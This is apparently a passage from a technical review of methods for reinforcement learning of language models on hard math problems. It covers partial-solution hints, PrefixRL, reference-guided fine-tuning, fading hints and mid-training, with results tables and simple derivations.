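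### Starting from part of a human solution

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Qwen3-4B-Instruct in *POPE*. They chose competition problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. When they sampled again, the model succeeded in 0.57 percent of attempts on average, so it could solve at least some of the problems.

Before trying hints, the researchers tried three ways to make the model explore more. One was an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens. It solved about as many hard problems as plain GRPO, and the model's output grew increasingly random. Another raised the upper clipping limit so that tokens in a rare success could gain more probability in one update, but this also made the output more random without solving more problems. The researchers argue that one update is too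 small to teach the model the whole successful response and mostly raises the probability of words such as "Wait" or "maybe", after which the text could continue in many ways.

The third method rewarded the model for solving a problem at least once in k attempts, and larger values of k gave worse results. This is partly because the formula also gives credit to failures in a group that contains a success. With eight rollouts, one success and k = 4, each failure gets 43 percent of the success's credit. At k = 8, each failure gets as much credit as the success, so every advantage is zero.

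To make the hints, the researchers cut each human-written solution at several evenly spaced points and kept the shortest opening from which the base model solved the problem at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They prompted the model to study the partial solution and continue from it. Half of the hard prompts in training included a hint. The researchers never trained the model to reproduce the hints.

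The table gives the success rates on the 256 hard problems, without hints, in percent.

| Training set | pass@1, no hints in training | pass@1, hints in training | pass@16, no hints in training | pass@16, hints in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 13.6 | 15.5 | 32.9 | 42.5 |
| Hard plus 256 easier problems | 8.2 | 14.3 | 23.8 | 38.9 |
| Hard plus 1,000 easier problems | 2.2 | 14.0 | 25.1 | 36.4 |

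Plain reinforcement learning made considerable progress when the training set contained only hard problems, and hints added only 2 points to pass@1. Hints helped much more when the set also contained easier problems. Qu and colleagues attribute the poor results without hints to ray interference, in which progress on easy problems hinders progress on hard ones. The hard problems also made up only a fifth of the largest set without hints, so the model probably practised them less. Either way, the results agree with those of Cheng and colleagues on mathematics, but not with the results on star graphs and multiplication, where some easier problems helped.

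These scores come from the problems the model trained on, so they could partly reflect memorised answers. The gains were smaller on new problems. With 1,000 easier problems in the mixture, hints raised pass@1 from 37.0 to 40.5 percent on HMMT 2025, a competition harder than AIME, but only from 61.9 to 62.0 percent on AIME 2025.

### Does the model come to depend on the hint?

A model could learn to finish other people's solutions without learning to start its own. Qu and colleagues tested for this by changing the instruction so that the model had to continue from the hint without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. With this change, the model solved more problems with hints but fewer without them.

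They think the original instruction worked better because the model often went back over the hint's steps in its own words, and so practised reasoning from points near the start of the problem that it could also reach without help. If that is right, the method needs a model that follows instructions well and already tends to revisit its work, and a weak base model may do neither.

### Reusing the model's own rare successes

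Hints can also come from the base model itself. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all 512 attempts, then kept sampling from the model until they had one correct solution to each. They cut each solution at three random points between 40 and 80 percent of its length, which gave them 3,000 problems with a partial solution attached. Their method, PrefixRL, trained on these and the 1,000 original problems.

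If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, finding one solution to each of 1,000 problems takes a million attempts on average. The trainer has to do this search only once. Each solution then supplies starting points for the rest of the run, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a rare success in one round of updates and then discards it.

The paper proves a related result for a variant of the natural policy gradient. If finding each solution takes at most R attempts, the number of updates needed grows only with log R, apart from errors in estimating future rewards. Raising R from a thousand to a million would therefore roughly double the updates, although the search would take a thousand times as much computation. The proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces all the collected solutions.

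In the experiments, PrefixRL reached the same training reward as the strongest alternative with half the compute, even counting the initial search. That alternative fine-tuned the model on the same solutions before reinforcement learning. With the same compute, PrefixRL's accuracy on the original training problems without hints was 45 points higher for Llama and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On AIME 2025, Llama's pass@1 rose from 38.2 to 61.3 percent.

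The Llama model wrote its own hints in this case, rather than getting them from a stronger model, but it wasn't a plain base model. The researchers had already fine-tuned it on a public collection of long reasoning solutions because the original Llama doesn't reason at length. Hints written by Qwen worked about as well for Llama as its own did.

Setlur and colleagues also trained models only on problems that included a partial solution as a hint, to see whether the skill would carry over to the original problems. Accuracy rose first with hints of about the length used in training, then with shorter hints, and eventually with none. This took much longer when the model trained only with very long hints, and some improvement without hints appeared after about 800 steps.

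During training, the model moved away from an approach it was shown. On one problem, more than half of the partial solutions mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in nearly 90 percent of its continuations. As training went on, it used the theorem less and switched to another that had appeared in under 2 percent of responses. The same shift happened when the model attempted the problem without a partial solution. This suggests that training changed how the model approached the whole problem, not only how it continued a partial solution. But the evidence comes from keyword searches of responses to only two problems.

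### Turning human solutions into the model's own

Training a model directly on human solutions often works badly. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on full solutions to the hard problems, it solved them in 2.0 percent of attempts, and its AIME 2025 score fell from 48 to 34 percent. Human solutions are short and leave out much of the working, so a model that imitates them may lose its own, more thorough way of reasoning.

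Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, had the model rewrite the solutions first. They showed Qwen3-4B-Instruct the first 80 percent of the sentences in a human solution and asked it to solve the problem from the beginning. They kept the correct responses, added correct ones it had written without help, and fine-tuned the model on both before reinforcement learning. They used only problems that the model had solved in less than a quarter of its attempts.

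Seeing most of the solution helped the model only slightly. With 64 attempts at each of 4,428 problems, it solved 68.6 percent without help and 70.8 percent with it. It solved 5.9 percent of the problems only with help and 3.6 percent only without it, so many of these differences were probably luck. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't follow the more advanced solutions, and that the automatic checker rejected some valid answers, particularly proofs.

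The table shows the scores after reinforcement learning, in percent. BeyondAIME is a harder set of 100 problems.

| Fine-tuning beforehand | Group size | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 63.2 | 54.3 | 36.1 |
| Own solutions only | 16 | 66.2 | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| Own and guided solutions | 16 | 67.0 | 56.7 | 37.4 |
| None | 64 | 67.1 | 60.5 | 39.8 |
| Own solutions only | 64 | 68.3 | 60.8 | 38.3 |
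| Own and guided solutions | 64 | 70.0 | 61.6 | 40.3 |

The gains from fine-tuning on guided solutions are small, and a single AIME problem is worth more than 3 points. Larger groups helped at least as much and needed no extra rollouts, because the researchers used fewer prompts and kept each step at 8,192 responses. The fine-tuning, by contrast, required sampling 64 responses with help and 64 without for every problem, which takes as many responses as about 70 steps of the later training.

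The model had no hints in these tests, so it wasn't depending on them. Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions gave much worse results, both before and after reinforcement learning.

### Hints that grow and fade

A trainer can also combine the two approaches by giving hints during reinforcement learning and then teaching the model to solve problems without them. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) divides each reference solution into segments and starts with no hint. After each pass through the data, the hint for a problem grows by one segment if every unaided attempt failed, and shrinks by one if any succeeded. With four unaided attempts per pass, the hint tends to shrink once the success rate exceeds about 16 percent.

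The model then tries again with the hint. If a hinted response earns more reward than every unaided one, the trainer fine-tunes the model to produce that response to the original prompt, without the hint. The model therefore learns from its own text and trains on prompts without hints, like those it will receive later.

Phan and colleagues prove how much this can save in a model with one prompt and two responses, like the one in the second section. With b responses per visit to the prompt, plain GRPO's expected wait for its first mixed group is at least

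1 / (b · p0)

visits. With hints, every accepted response raises the score z by at least a fixed amount until the policy reaches the target success rate. The score starts at about −ln(1/p0), so the number of accepted responses needed grows only with ln(1/p0). The table uses eight responses per visit and a target of 50 percent.

| p0 | Minimum expected wait with plain GRPO | Distance the score must rise |
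|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 125 visits | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 125,000 visits | 13.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning was fast in the second section for the same reason.

The theorem assumes that a strong enough hint produces a success with at least some fixed probability, however small p0 is. It therefore doesn't cover the hardest cases, in which the model can't use the solution even when given it. The proof shows how the wait grows as p0 falls, but gives only a loose upper limit on its length. With four unaided attempts per visit and a target of 50 percent, that limit would be 512 visits for each accepted response, even if one segment of the solution always led to success.

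A simulation in the same paper shows the intended effect more clearly. Each problem required a series of decisions, and the hard problems included four on which the policy had no initial preference for the right choice. Plain GRPO reached 99.1 percent on new easy problems and 0.0 percent on new hard ones. The method with fading hints reached 99.5 percent on the hard ones after accepting an average of 7.4 hinted responses per run. So few were enough because the same few decisions came up in many problems.

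The reference solutions were deliberately wrong for three of the eight kinds of hard decision. A policy trained to imitate them directly reached only 12.8 percent, because it learned the errors too. When the policy always saw the full solution as a hint, including the final answer, it learned to copy the answer and scored 1 percent without the hint, no better than chance. Similarly, a real model that always had full hints soon earned high rewards with very short responses but did poorly on problems without hints.

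The evidence on language models is less clear. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems and raised its average score on four benchmarks from 16.1 to 26.8 percent, while GRPO reached 19.7 percent. But on AIME 2024, the hardest of the four, the model scored only 5.1 percent, against 4.3 percent for GRPO. Most of the gain came from easier benchmarks such as MATH-500, where the score rose from 39.8 to 55.2 percent. Some of this gain may come from formatting, because Roy and colleagues measured a Qwen model of the same size at 54.2 percent on MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning. The training also went through the problems only three times, far fewer than the many repeated visits in the theorem.

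### Further pre-training on reasoning text

Hints and guided solutions apply to particular problems, while mid-training is meant to make useful ways of reasoning more likely in general, including on problems without a prepared solution.

In *OctoThinker* (2025), researchers trained a Llama model on 100 billion tokens of mathematical web text and started reinforcement learning from three points in that training run.

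| Tokens of mathematical text | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | Clearly the weakest | Lowest |
| 70 billion | About equal to 100 billion | Higher |
| 100 billion | About equal to 70 billion | Highest |

The last 30 billion tokens therefore helped in a way that the base model's scores didn't show, possibly because they made some good solutions less rare without making them common enough to affect the average score. Rahman and colleagues found that the kind of text matters too. Both studies needed far more data than priming does, and the *OctoThinker* comparison showed better final results but did not show a shorter stall.

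In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller set of problems and let the model write its own training text. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to solve each of GSM8K's grade-school problems in up to 64 ways, such as working backwards or splitting the problem into parts. The descriptions of these approaches came from the mathematician George Pólya's *How to Solve It*. The model wrote 128 responses for every problem and approach. The researchers discarded the wrong ones, and a separate reward model picked the remaining one that best followed the approach.

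They then fine-tuned the model on the selected solutions and trained it with GRPO. The table shows the average pass@64, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary correct solutions by the model | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| 16 approaches per problem | 47.7 | 48.1 |
| 64 approaches per problem | 48.2 | 47.6 |

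Reinforcement learning alone lowered pass@64, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. After preparation with 16 approaches, pass@64 stayed about the same during reinforcement learning, so much of the final advantage came from keeping abilities the model would otherwise have lost.

RRV and colleagues explain this by looking at how a single update changes the next token. If the model gives one token a probability of 1 − ε, an update on that token changes its probability by about

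η · A · ε²

where η is the learning rate and A the advantage. If the model instead divides its probability evenly among N tokens, the change is about

η · A · (1/N) · (1 − 1/N)

At 99 percent confidence, the first expression equals 0.0001 times ηA. With four equally likely tokens, the second equals 0.19 times ηA, almost 1,900 times as much. When a response fails, a model that knows several approaches also shifts probability mainly to the other approaches. In a sample of one response to each of 30 AIME 2024 problems, 17 responses (57 percent) combined several approaches after reinforcement learning, compared with 7 (23 percent) before.

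Varied solutions mattered more than the number of problems. For the same number of training examples, 463 problems solved in 16 ways each gave about 7 percent better results, in relative terms, than 7,408 problems solved once each. When the solutions followed the right approaches but reached wrong answers, the final model did worse than one with no preparation. The wrong Countdown solutions that Gandhi and colleagues used did not cause this harm, perhaps because they still contained sound checking and backtracking, whereas a wrong solution to a word problem may teach faulty reasoning.

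This method doesn't need a stronger model to write solutions. After reinforcement learning, the model prepared this way had a higher pass@64 than one that had first imitated the larger model QwQ-32B. But generating 128 responses for each of 64 approaches to 7,473 problems requires about 61 million responses in total, and using 16 approaches would still require about 15 million. The method also needs problems that the model can already solve in several ways, so it can't supply a solution to a hard problem that the model can't solve.

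### When nobody has a solution

Most of the hint methods need a written solution to every hard problem, and PrefixRL needs the base model to find a solution by chance. At the speed of the DELTA run in the seventh section, finding a solution that appears once in ten million attempts would take about 39 days per problem.

A trainer without a solution can still use further pre-training or easier problems. If the checker can measure progress, partial credit can also serve as a warm-up, as it did for DELTA. These methods can make a first success more likely but don't guarantee one. Even with a solution, a hint may fail if the model lacks the necessary knowledge. Qu and colleagues expect such cases to need new training text based on the solution, but they leave open how to write it.

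Setlur and colleagues also tried using the solution to a different problem as the hint. They took two hard problems that the same general strategy could solve, and trained the model on the first with the second and its solution in the prompt. The model's pass@4 on the first problem reached 63 percent, compared with 18 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning on that problem. It also reached 60 percent on the second problem without the solution in the prompt. An unrelated problem in the prompt gave no such benefit, so the trainer has to know which solved problem resembles the unsolved one.
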